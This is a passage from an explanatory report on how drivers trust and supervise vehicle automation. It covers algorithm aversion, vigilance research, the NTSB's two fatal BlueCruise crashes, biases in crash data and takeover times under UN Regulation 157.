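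Wording also affected research results. Langer and colleagues were partly repeating an earlier study, which had found no significant difference between people's trust in a manager and in an algorithm to assign work. They also found no significant difference when they used the terms "robot" and "computer program", but with the other four terms, including "algorithm", people trusted the manager more. Two studies of similar systems can therefore disagree because one uses the term "AI" and the other uses "program". The healthcare review found that publications on trust in AI outnumbered those on trust in automation for the first time in 2024, by 264 to 214. Some of the growth in publications on AI may come from researchers using "AI" for systems they would previously have called automation.

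### When people avoid algorithms and when they prefer them

Researchers have separately studied whether people prefer advice from an algorithm or a human. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), Dietvorst and colleagues coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 for people's tendency to disregard algorithmic advice that is better than human judgement. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, summarises the finding that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human forecaster who makes the same mistake. This may be because people initially expect an algorithm to be nearly perfect, or because they doubt it can learn from its mistakes.

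Logg and colleagues described the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in 2019. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), people who show it follow the same advice more readily from an algorithm than from a person, often with little idea of how the algorithm works.

*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) suggests that which tendency appears depends partly on the task. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) associates aversion with subjective or emotional tasks, high-risk decisions and systems whose workings people can't see. Similarly, Langer and colleagues' participants expected machines to beat humans at predicting the weather and identifying faces, but expected humans to do better at diagnosing mental illness and judging job interviews. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* also cites research in which people were less averse to an algorithm when they could influence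 its process or adjust its output, though having a say over its inputs did not reduce their aversion.

Driving has features of both lists. Keeping a safe distance is a technical task, which favours appreciation, but the stakes are high and the driver is there to see every error. She might trust the system too much at first, then lose that trust after one bad scare. The loss may not last, since trust recovered quickly in the experiment by Kraus et al., at least after a harmless malfunction.

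These studies do not show that AI is a special case, because they compare algorithms with people, and many of the algorithms were conventional. Dietvorst and colleagues, for example, told participants about a "sophisticated" statistical model that forecast how students would perform. Paper mill operators were rejecting useful automatic controllers long before the term "algorithm aversion" existed.

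### How opaque was the old automation?

Sceptics can reply to all four proposed differences that conventional automation was also opaque to its users. Lee and See were writing about conventional automation in 2004 when they said that people rely on trust where a system is too complex to understand. The healthcare review draws a firm contrast between old and new systems, but it also gives several examples of misplaced trust in older ones. Operators relied too heavily on the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine whose software faults caused severe harm. Drug warnings appeared so often that clinicians distrusted them and routinely overrode them.

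People can be opaque too. Fischer and Schellenbach (2026) observe in *Analyzing Trust in AI* that patients trust doctors who never explain how they reached a diagnosis, and passengers trust taxi drivers without knowing what they are thinking. Laws, shared norms and institutions that hold people to account partly make up for what patients and passengers cannot check. On this view, a driver doesn't need to understand her car's software any more than her doctor's reasoning, provided that someone competent has examined the software and will answer for it.

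There is no agreed boundary between AI and other automation. Bach and colleagues cite a report that found eight definitions of AI in documents from national and international bodies. Many driver assistance systems combine learned object recognition with written braking rules, so the same car could be classed as using AI or conventional automation, depending on the definition.

Feng takes a middle position. Whatever software is driving, a driver can look at the road without understanding what is happening on it, and the aim is still to match the driver's reliance to the system's ability. Existing models of trust may need only new data to fit conversational vehicles. Adding a language model to a car does not by itself show that the driver's trust has changed in any way.

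The evidence suggests that, for drivers, trusting AI differs from trusting conventional automation in degree. Drivers couldn't inspect the old software either, and they could learn little from experience about its rare failures. The change is greater for manufacturers. The designers of an aircraft's altitude hold can tell a pilot most of what will make it fail. Designers of conventional software do miss faults, as they did with the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, but they have a specification to check the code against. The maker of a learned driving system can report how often it failed in testing and under what conditions, but after a major update those figures describe a version that is no longer on the road.

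## Can a driver supervise a system that rarely fails?

A carmaker can sell a driving feature as Level 2 without being able to list everything its software will misread, because at that level the driver must notice the software's mistakes. This works only if the driver is watching when a serious mistake happens, which may be once in several years. Psychologists had doubts about this kind of monitoring decades before cars could steer themselves.

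### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic paper on this question is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, about people who run industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a process because they think human operators are unreliable, then leave the operators whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. The operators are left mostly to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. People are bad at monitoring, and doing it for long enough makes them worse at taking over.

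Manual control skills fade without practice, so a formerly expert operator may have become clumsy by the time the automation fails. She also takes over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal operation. She must also know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, whereas a Level 2 driver may get a few seconds' notice or none.

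If a company installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, even an attentive operator cannot check each decision in time. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A driver has the advantage of seeing the road for herself, but she can't tell whether the car has detected the lorry ahead. If she waits to find out, she uses up the time she would need to brake.

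Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, so the plant relied on skills that their successors would never acquire. Today's drivers also learned to drive by hand, but supervising a car is a separate job, and their training for it may be only an owner's manual and a demonstration at the dealership.

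### What rarity does to attention

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and report whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed more jumps after the first half hour than during it. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and Bainbridge relied on it when she wrote that even a motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens.

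The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, draws on this research to explain two crashes described below. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) cites decades of studies from several industries as evidence that people are "poorly suited for automation monitoring tasks".

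A driver can also watch the road and still lose situation awareness, which is knowing what is around you, what it means and what is about to happen. For example, the tail lights of a car stopped on a motorway at night look much like those of a moving car. The main sign that the car is stationary is that its image grows as you approach, but it grows slowly at first, so a driver who isn't expecting a stopped car may take a while to recognise one.

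In the laboratory, people are much more likely to miss hazards they don't expect. In one experiment that the NTSB cites, people watched very short clips of road scenes, half of which contained a hazard. The researchers adjusted the length of the clips so that people were right about 80% of the time, which took less than half a second for sudden, obvious hazards. In another experiment, only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, and people missed 57% of the hazards, which were shown briefly.

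When engineers make failures rarer, they may also make drivers worse at catching the failures that remain. Suppose a fleet of cars gets into 1,000 situations a year that will end in a crash unless the driver steps in. If drivers miss 1% of them, there are 10 crashes. If an update then makes these situations ten times rarer, but the drivers relax and miss 10% of them, there are still 10 crashes. The table adds other invented cases.

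| Failures a year | Share the driver misses | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 100 | 5% | 5 |
| 100 | 30% | 30 |
| 5 | 100% | 5 |

The number of crashes equals the number of system failures multiplied by the share the driver misses, so a tenfold improvement in the software reduces crashes only if that share grows less than tenfold. The driver can't miss more than 100% of failures, so if she started by missing 1%, a system more than a hundred times as reliable would be safer even if she never looked up. Smaller improvements can increase crashes if they lead drivers to stop watching a system that still fails too often to go unsupervised.

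Across the two laboratory experiments, hazards became fifty times rarer while the share that volunteers missed roughly tripled, from about 20% to 57%. At those rates, people would miss far fewer hazards in total. But the results don't settle whether this holds in real cars, because the figures come from separate studies and the volunteers' task was to look for hazards. A driver whose car has steered itself for an hour could be doing other things.

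### What drivers do on real roads

According to the NTSB, numerous studies that used in-car cameras to record ordinary driving found that drivers do more things unrelated to driving when a Level 2 system is on than when they drive by hand. In 2021 and again in 2025, Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reported that drivers handled phones and in-car screens more when the system was on. Morando and colleagues at MIT studied where Tesla drivers looked before and after they switched Autopilot off. They found that glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on, both on average and among the longest glances.

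Part of the difference may come from where people use these systems. Drivers pay less attention when they think a situation is less risky, and an empty motorway is a natural place both to switch on the automation and to look at a phone. The 2025 study by Reagan and colleagues also found that drivers using a newer system, which could steer for longer without interruption, did considerably more non-driving tasks than drivers using an earlier system from the same manufacturer. This difference is harder to explain by where the systems were used. It is close to what Bainbridge would have predicted, although drivers who text more do not necessarily miss more hazards.

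The NTSB also describes how the habit could grow over months of ownership. A driver learns which situations the car handles without help, such as a straight road with little traffic, and stops watching in those. Like the driver who made 200 uneventful trips, she has real experience but can learn little from it about rare failures. The account is plausible, but the NTSB gives no measurements of this process, so there is better evidence for the distraction itself than for how it develops.

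In a 2024 survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli of the IIHS, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across three manufacturers. The more comfortable owners also reported doing more non-driving activities at the wheel. Drivers who are watching the road can also be at risk. In a 2018 study by Victor and colleagues, drivers saw a hazard coming but expected the car to deal with it.

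Manufacturers use reminders to keep drivers attentive, but drivers find ways to satisfy the reminders without watching the road. Many systems infer attention from small turning forces on the steering wheel. In a 2025 study by Mueller and colleagues, drivers using such a system got a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. A nudge of the wheel clears the warning even if the driver doesn't look up. On the trip that ended in a fatal crash at Williston, Florida, in 2016, Tesla's Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The driver in a later fatal crash, at Mountain View, California, was playing a game on his phone. Some drivers also hang a weight on the wheel, a trick common enough that the IIHS includes it in its tests.

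A camera pointed at the driver's face is harder to fool with a weight. The two cars in the NTSB's 2026 report had one.

### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

Both cars were 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways that Ford has mapped and approved. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze. If she looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, the car alerts her, and if she ignores a series of increasingly urgent alerts, it slows down. A 0.2-second glance at the road resets the five-second timer.

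At 9:48 on a clear Saturday evening, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10, with BlueCruise steering and the navigation screen showing the route to a charging station. The car was in the middle of three lanes, doing 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in a 70 mph zone. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The road was straight and lit, and he had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds. A driver ahead of him had seen it and changed lanes.

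The car alerted him with a message and a chime 29 seconds before the crash, and again 8 seconds before. Each alert meant that he had been looking away for at least five seconds. In the last five seconds, the camera recorded this sequence:

- Navigation screen, 1.4 seconds
- Road, 0.4 seconds
- Navigation screen, 1.6 seconds
- Road, 0.4 seconds
- Navigation screen, 1.0 second
- Road, 0.2 seconds

Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered. The Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver had minor injuries and told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

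No alert sounded in those five seconds because each glance at the road had reset the timer. The monitoring system classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. The NTSB calculates that he spent between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away. His last three glances at the screen were each within the two seconds that US guidelines for in-car devices allow. But in a simulator study of manual driving by Horrey and Wickens (2007), drivers who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard when they looked back, whereas this driver looked back for less than half a second between those glances.

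The car's failure to brake was partly by design. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. At long range the sensors may misidentify a sign or a bridge as a stopped car, and braking hard for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was switched on, but it activates only when it detects a hazard with very high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to recognise a stationary vehicle at such a speed at night. The driver was therefore almost the only safeguard.

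The NTSB rules out inexperience as a factor because the driver had owned the car from new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. But he could hardly have learned from that driving about a limit that appears only when the car approaches a stationary object in its lane at motorway speed. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system but did not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

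### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford through roadworks on Interstate 95 with BlueCruise on. She was going 72.4 mph (117 km/h) where the limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had pulled up behind it to help. A car ahead of the Ford swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford drove into the back of the Elantra, again without braking or steering. The crash killed the Prius's driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra's driver, who was getting out of it. The woman in the Ford had minor injuries.

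The driver had received one alert for looking away, 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds before impact, the monitoring system recorded her gaze as on the windscreen and classed her as attentive with high confidence. The only picture the camera saved, taken two seconds before impact, shows her upright with her eyes open, holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel with her thumb wrapped around it.

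Investigators put a man in the same posture in another Mach-E and had him look at a phone held between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The camera could not capture anything in that area from its position, so the system recorded every look at the phone as a look through the windscreen.

The woman had also been drinking. The NTSB estimates from a hospital test several hours later that her blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. A blood sample also contained THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, though it could not show when she had last used any. She told police that the car was in "auto drive" and going no faster than 64 mph.

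This car recorded more about its sensors than the one in San Antonio did. The sensors detected the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact with a confidence of 0, but emergency braking requires a confidence of 5. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help.

The time an attentive driver would have had is less certain. The bend and crest in the road left at least 160 metres of clear view, which is five seconds of travel at her speed and nearly eight at the speed limit. The swerving car may have blocked some of that view, and the module that tracked that car kept only the last two seconds of data before the crash. The NTSB still concludes that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to at least start avoiding the Elantra.

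### What the investigators concluded, and Ford's answer

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, likely by the navigation screen, which it attributes to overreliance on the automation. Contributing factors were the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes intoxication, though the NTSB could not establish why he had stopped. The probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's impairment by alcohol, which cannabis may have worsened, and distraction, likely by a phone, which again stemmed from overreliance. The NTSB also cites the driver's speed and faults Ford for letting BlueCruise run at that speed in roadworks. Ford's speed-limiting feature was optional, and drivers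 could set it to allow up to 20 mph above the limit.

"Overreliance" is an inference in both cases, because investigators were unable to interview either Ford driver and no instrument measured what the drivers believed about their cars. The inference is stronger for San Antonio. A sober driver with a clean record spent around half of the last 30 seconds before the crash looking away from the road, which is hard to do for long in a car that needs steering. The inference is weaker for Philadelphia, because a driver with that much alcohol in her blood might well have crashed in any car. The NTSB says only that her disengagement was at least partly due to the automation.

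The NTSB made six new recommendations. It asked Ford to make its monitoring add up short glances and distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, and to require emergency braking and tighter speed limits whenever BlueCruise is on. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, to require all new Level 2 cars to monitor drivers better, record automation data and automatically notify the manufacturer of crashes. It also asked the Department of Transportation to issue design guidelines for Level 2 systems, which the United States does not have. The NTSB cannot impose these measures, but NHTSA can, and it was running its own investigation of BlueCruise in March 2026, according to Carrier Management (2026).

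Ford replied that it would seriously consider the recommendations and that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", Skores reported in the CNN article *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. A Ford spokesperson also called alcohol impairment "a key factor", according to a report ArcaMax carried. But in the San Antonio crash, the man who had been drinking was in the stationary Honda, and police found no sign that the driver of the Ford was intoxicated.

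Ford's point about defects is compatible with most of what the NTSB found, since a cruise control that ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph is working as Ford designed it. But the supervising driver has to intervene whenever the car doesn't respond to a stopped vehicle, whether the cause is a broken part or a design decision.

Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence. According to Newsday, the case was still pending, with no trial date, around the time of the NTSB's March 2026 hearing.

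### Counting crashes without counting miles

Two crashes can show how supervision fails, but not how often. Larger collections of crashes have their own problems. One is that they depend on manufacturers finding out about crashes. US manufacturers must report a serious crash to NHTSA if a Level 2 system was on within the preceding 30 seconds. Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an online forum for Mach-E owners. It found out about the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB phoned to ask about it.

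Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes and Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total from all manufacturers. Tesla's cars may well crash more often in this mode, or their owners may use it more. But Tesla learned of 83% of its cases from data transmitted by the cars, while Ford's data programmes do not transmit whether an airbag has deployed. The NTSB concludes that the database probably misses many crashes, so comparing brands by their totals would penalise companies that detect more of their crashes.

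Because official crash statistics in China do not record whether a car had driver assistance, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used news stories in *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China*. They took reports from some 37,000 news sites, government sites and social media accounts between 2015 and August 2025, used a language model to extract the details, and compared 4,669 crashes in which a Level 1 or Level 2 system was in use with 324,869 others. Distracted driving was a factor in 28.7% of the crashes with automation and 9.8% of the others. Fatigue (18.5% against 12.1%) and speeding (24.0% against 13.1%) were also more common in the crashes with automation.

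These figures fit the camera studies, but the way news gets written could also produce them. A journalist has much more reason to mention driver assistance if the driver was watching a video than if he was paying attention and skidded on ice. If the story doesn't mention it, the crash is counted as an ordinary one.

An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that 1,000 crashes happen with the automation on, and that the driver was distracted in 100 of them, about the same share as in other cars. If reporters mention the automation in 60 of those 100 cases but in only 150 of the other 900, a researcher will find 210 crashes with the automation on, and the driver will have been distracted in 60 of them, or 29%. Selective reporting could therefore account for the whole difference in the Chinese result, but nobody knows the true reporting rates, so the result may still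 be right.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards dramatic stories and add that people involved in a crash may worry about liability and blame something other than themselves. Brake problems appear in 48.0% of the crashes with automation, but Zhao and colleagues suspect this reflects muddled handovers between driver and car more than broken brakes. Much of the information is also missing. For example, only 1,184 reports of crashes with automation gave the time of day. The paper's count of crashes with automation is also inconsistent, as its tables give 2,258, less than half the total in its text.

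Even perfect reports would leave out exposure, meaning how far people drove with the system on and in what conditions. Zhao and colleagues found that 65.3% of crashes with automation happened at night, against 29.1% of other crashes. If drivers mostly switch these systems on for long night journeys, we would expect such a difference even if automation had no effect on safety. Similarly, we can't tell from a high share of distracted drivers among the crashes whether crashes per kilometre went up or down.

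Crash records count only the failures that drivers missed. When a driver catches a failure, for example by noticing a stopped car and braking in time, it doesn't appear in crash records. Without those cases, nobody can calculate what share of failures drivers miss, or tell whether that share is rising as the software improves.

Comparing similar cars with and without the feature avoids part of this problem. In a 2024 study summarised by the NTSB, Cicchino of the IIHS made this comparison for Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. After adjusting for factors such as headlight quality, Cicchino found that cars with Level 2 systems crashed no less often than similar cars with only crash avoidance features, such as emergency braking. The invented fleet with its 10 crashes would produce the same result. The result would also appear if few owners used the feature,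 because the study counted cars as having Level 2 whether or not it was switched on.

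## How quickly and how well can a driver take back control?

At Level 3 the driver no longer has to watch for rare failures, but she may not have looked at the road for twenty minutes when the takeover request comes.

### From the chime to steady driving

For the woman who was watching a film when her car detected the cones, taking over involves roughly six steps:

1. Request: she has to notice the warning and realise that the car wants her to drive.
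2. Eyes to the road: she looks up from the screen.
3. Hands to the wheel: she puts down anything she is holding, takes the wheel and moves her foot to the pedals.
4. Understanding the scene: she sees which lane the cones block and checks whether there is a lorry alongside.
5. First deliberate input: she steers or brakes.
6. Stable driving: she corrects any error in her first input and settles at a suitable speed in the right lane.

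The steps overlap, and a driver in a hurry may reach the fifth before finishing the fourth. Takeover time ends at the fifth step, which is easy to record because sensors already measure steering wheel angle and brake pedal position, but no sensor records when the driver understands the scene.

Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready to drive did not change significantly with the situation, probably because that part of the response is close to a reflex. But the time drivers need to understand the road depends on what is on it, so they can be physically ready to drive before they know how to respond.

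Takeover time doesn't measure how safely a driver responds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites several studies in which people under high mental workload or with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. For example, a driver who brakes hard 1.5 seconds after the takeover chime, without checking her mirrors, and is nearly hit by the van behind would have a shorter takeover time than one who takes four seconds, sees a gap and moves smoothly into the next lane.

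To judge how well people take over, researchers also measure what happens next, such as how sharply the car brakes or swerves and how close it comes to a collision. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators of this kind and found no generally accepted standard. Researchers in one study treated a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover, while those in another objected that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly. Studies that use different indicators can reach opposite conclusions, which is one reason most of the firm numbers are about how quickly drivers take over.

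### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments, published between 2000 and 2018, with 4,556 participants. The experiments covered Level 2 automation and above, and participants had their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals. The average takeover times from 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

The range is so wide largely because the tasks differed between experiments. In one, people had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, the car began a 60-second countdown, and people took almost 20 seconds. They probably could have acted much sooner but had no reason to.

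Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction, taken from research on ordinary braking, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. The average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in urgent conditions, such as a collision eight seconds away or less, and 3.95 seconds when urgency was low. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position first, so a long takeover time may mean that the driver is being careful.

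The best evidence on what makes drivers take back control faster or slower comes from experiments that changed one factor and kept the rest constant. The table gives the average differences Zhang and colleagues found.

| Change in the experiment | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of staying alert* | +1.19 s |
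| Other traffic on the road* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a light alone* | −1.41 s |

\* Based on five or fewer studies.

Watching a film on a dashboard screen delays a driver's takeover much less than using a handheld phone. In related work, Zhang and colleagues found that people needed more time to move their arms from another task to the controls than to notice and process the request. Tasks that occupied only the ears or the mind had no significant effect on takeover time. They can still be dangerous, because a driver absorbed in a phone call may steer promptly but understand less of what is around her.

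A warning light alone works badly, since someone watching a film can miss it. Otherwise, the type of warning matters less. In a 2019 study by Yoon and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues summarise, people watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual request, 2.23 to a sound, 2.18 to a vibration and 1.95 to all three together. Response times within each group typically varied by about a second, more than the difference between the slowest and fastest warnings.

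Drivers take over more slowly in heavy traffic, where they have more to check. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Older drivers were about as fast, at 2.41 and 3.41 seconds. Other researchers found that older people took 4.33 seconds to stop reading and take over, compared with 3.61 seconds for younger people. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age across the six experiments that compared age groups directly. They suggest that older people may make up for slower reactions by driving more cautiously and becoming less absorbed in other tasks.

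These influences can compound. Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages, in which each factor multiplies the takeover time. For an urgent request with sound, to a Level 3 driver looking at a fixed screen on an otherwise empty road, the model gives 2.15 seconds. Holding a device multiplies this by about 1.26, and having to take other road users into account multiplies it by about 1.20. With both, the estimate is 3.25 seconds, about 50% longer. This is an average, so some drivers would take longer still.

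### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so participants may feel less need to hurry than they would on a motorway. Zhang and colleagues therefore trust the direction of the effects more than the exact number of seconds.

Liang and colleagues compare these results with a 2019 study by Favarò and colleagues of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half of the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis. The manufacturers' drivers were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, and they may have seen the problem before the car reported it. Their shorter times are therefore not evidence that real roads make drivers twice as fast, and are a poor guide to how quickly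 an owner who is watching a film would take over.

In other ways the experiments probably make drivers look faster than they would be in ordinary use. Of the 129 experiments, 92 tested the same people in more than one condition, and people are about a second faster the second time. An owner who has to take over twice a year would not get that practice. Researchers also left out participants who did not respond before time ran out, which lowers the average response time and hides the cases that matter most.

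Measurements from owners in real Level 3 cars would settle much of this, but they will be hard to collect now that manufacturers have withdrawn some of these cars from sale.

### What happens in seven seconds

Many experiments have used a time budget of seven seconds. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 194 metres in that time. A driver who first steers or brakes after 2.72 seconds has travelled 76 metres and has nearly 119 left. The driver can stop in that distance by braking at about 3.2 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

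However, the average tells us little about slower drivers. To estimate how many there might be, we need to assume how takeover times vary between people. They are usually skewed, with most drivers close together and a few taking much longer. A lognormal distribution has this shape. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that its mean is 2.72 seconds and its standard deviation is 1.5 seconds. The share of drivers who need more than seven seconds then follows in three steps:

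- The variance of the logarithm of takeover time is ln(1 + (1.5 / 2.72)²), or about 0.266. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.515.
- The mean of the logarithm is ln(2.72) − 0.266 / 2, or about 0.868.
- Seven seconds is (ln(7) − 0.868) / 0.515, or about 2.09, standard deviations above that mean. About 2% of a normal distribution lies beyond this point.

Most drivers in this example are faster than average because a slow minority pulls the mean up. Half act within 2.4 seconds. A symmetrical bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put only 0.2% of drivers beyond seven seconds, so ignoring the skew would understate the share of drivers this slow by a factor of about eight.

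The standard deviation of 1.5 seconds is an assumption. Zhang and colleagues report 1.45 seconds, but that measures how much the 520 averages differ from each other, not how much individual drivers differ. If the standard deviation for drivers were 3 seconds, with the same mean, about 7% would need more than seven seconds. Two systems could therefore have the same average takeover time while one left more than three times as many drivers without enough time.

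Even the 2% is too optimistic, because it counts only drivers who have done nothing by the time the car reaches the obstacle. At 100 km/h, a driver who first brakes after six seconds has 28 metres left, and no ordinary car can stop in that distance. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, about as hard as many cars can manage on a dry road, she needs 48 metres. She therefore has to start within about 5.3 seconds, and 6% of drivers in the example would not. At a gentler 4 metres per second squared, drivers would have to start within 3.5 seconds, and 23% would be too late.

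These figures assume that the car keeps its speed until the driver acts, that stopping is the only way to avoid a crash, and that she brakes at full force as soon as she touches the pedal. The first two assumptions make the outcome look worse than it may be, and the third makes it look better.

Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to estimate crash risk or choose a safe time budget. They note that a crash may result from a very slow response that occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 takeovers, for instance because the driver is asleep. A smooth curve fitted to the response times of alert volunteers can't be expected to predict such rare delays.

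### Too little time, and too much

Drivers given less time to take over do so faster, but not by enough to make up for the lost time. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers with a seven-second budget took over after 2.89 seconds on average, and those with a five-second budget took over after 2.10 seconds. This left the seven-second group 4.1 seconds after their first input and the five-second group 2.9 seconds.

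Liang and colleagues find that tight time budgets also lead some drivers, especially those sensitive to risk, to overreact. Gold and colleagues observed that drivers given seven seconds to take over still had poor situation awareness, and Eriksson and Stanton reported in 2017 that this may not be enough time for most drivers in real takeovers.

Researchers recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. For ten of these recommendations, Liang and colleagues subtracted the same study's takeover time from the recommended budget. On average, drivers needed 2.65 seconds to make their first input, which left another 6 seconds, more than two-thirds of the recommended budget, for what happens after it.

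With a very long time budget, the driver may take the request for a false alarm, and if she responds, she has to drive a stretch that the car could have handled. The evidence that long budgets do harm is weaker than the evidence against short ones. Wan and Wu tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds in 2018 and considered 10 seconds acceptable. Liang and colleagues cite that study as showing that the benefits level off, not that long budgets cause crashes. In another experiment, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues describe the relationship as an inverted U, in which outcomes improve with more time and then get worse. They base this on studies with different roads, tasks and measures, and do not estimate where the curve peaks.

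There may be no single best amount of time to give drivers to take back control. One study found seven seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. Liang and colleagues therefore favour time budgets that adapt to the driver and the situation.

### Testing the United Nations rules

UN Regulation No. 157 requires the takeover request to leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition but sets no minimum time budget. The manufacturer must demonstrate to the approval authorities that the time is sufficient. The fixed times in the regulation concern what the car does while it waits for the driver. The last column of the table shows how many drivers in the lognormal example would not yet have steered or braked.

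| Time after the request | What the car must do | Drivers yet to act |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Show a light, add a sound or vibration, turn off its own screens and keep driving | 100% |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Vibrate, if it is moving, and intensify the warning | 16% |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin the minimal risk manoeuvre, with hazard lights on | 0.3% |

The warnings fit the evidence well. The regulation does not allow requests made by light alone, the slowest kind in the experiments, and the car adds vibration for the minority who are slow to respond. Turning off the screens removes one distraction, but the driver can still hold a phone, and handheld devices caused one of the largest delays that Zhang and colleagues found. They recommend banning such devices wherever an urgent takeover is possible, but the regulation leaves rules about drivers' behaviour to other bodies.

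Ten seconds is longer than most experimental averages, but some drivers need more time. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers under no time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control. A driver who needed 25 seconds could find her car slowing down before she was ready. This is not necessarily dangerous, because she can still take over while it slows, and the manufacturer may let the car wait longer than ten seconds if the road allows it.

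The greater difficulty is that a car may not have ten seconds of clear road left when it makes the request. Suppose it is travelling at 130 km/h and detects a blocked lane 250 metres ahead. It would cover that distance in 6.9 seconds, and the regulation requires it to be able to stop before the obstruction. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the limit above which the regulation classes braking as an emergency manoeuvre, it needs 130 metres to stop. It must start braking about 3.3 seconds after it makes the request. In the lognormal example, about a quarter of drivers would not have touched the controls by then.

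Under the regulation, the car stops itself when its lane is blocked, so safety does not depend on a fast driver. This is sensible given how much takeover times vary. The driver then has to get the car moving again and past the cones. This protection works only if the car detects the obstruction and its brakes and control system are working. The regulation allows for the possibility that the system may no longer meet its requirements after a severe failure, such as the loss of an essential electronic control unit. The system must still try to hand over safely, but a slow driver would be in most danger in such a case, and the regulation does not guarantee a minimum time to take over.

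Stopping also creates a hazard. The car is normally not allowed to begin a lane change in the first three seconds of the manoeuvre. If it stops in its own lane, it becomes a stationary vehicle on a motorway, like the Honda that the Ford hit in San Antonio. Its hazard lights will be on, but an approaching driver using Level 2 automation may be looking at the navigation screen. The stopped car will not move off by itself, so someone inside has to wake up or recover enough to drive it away.

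### When the car lets go

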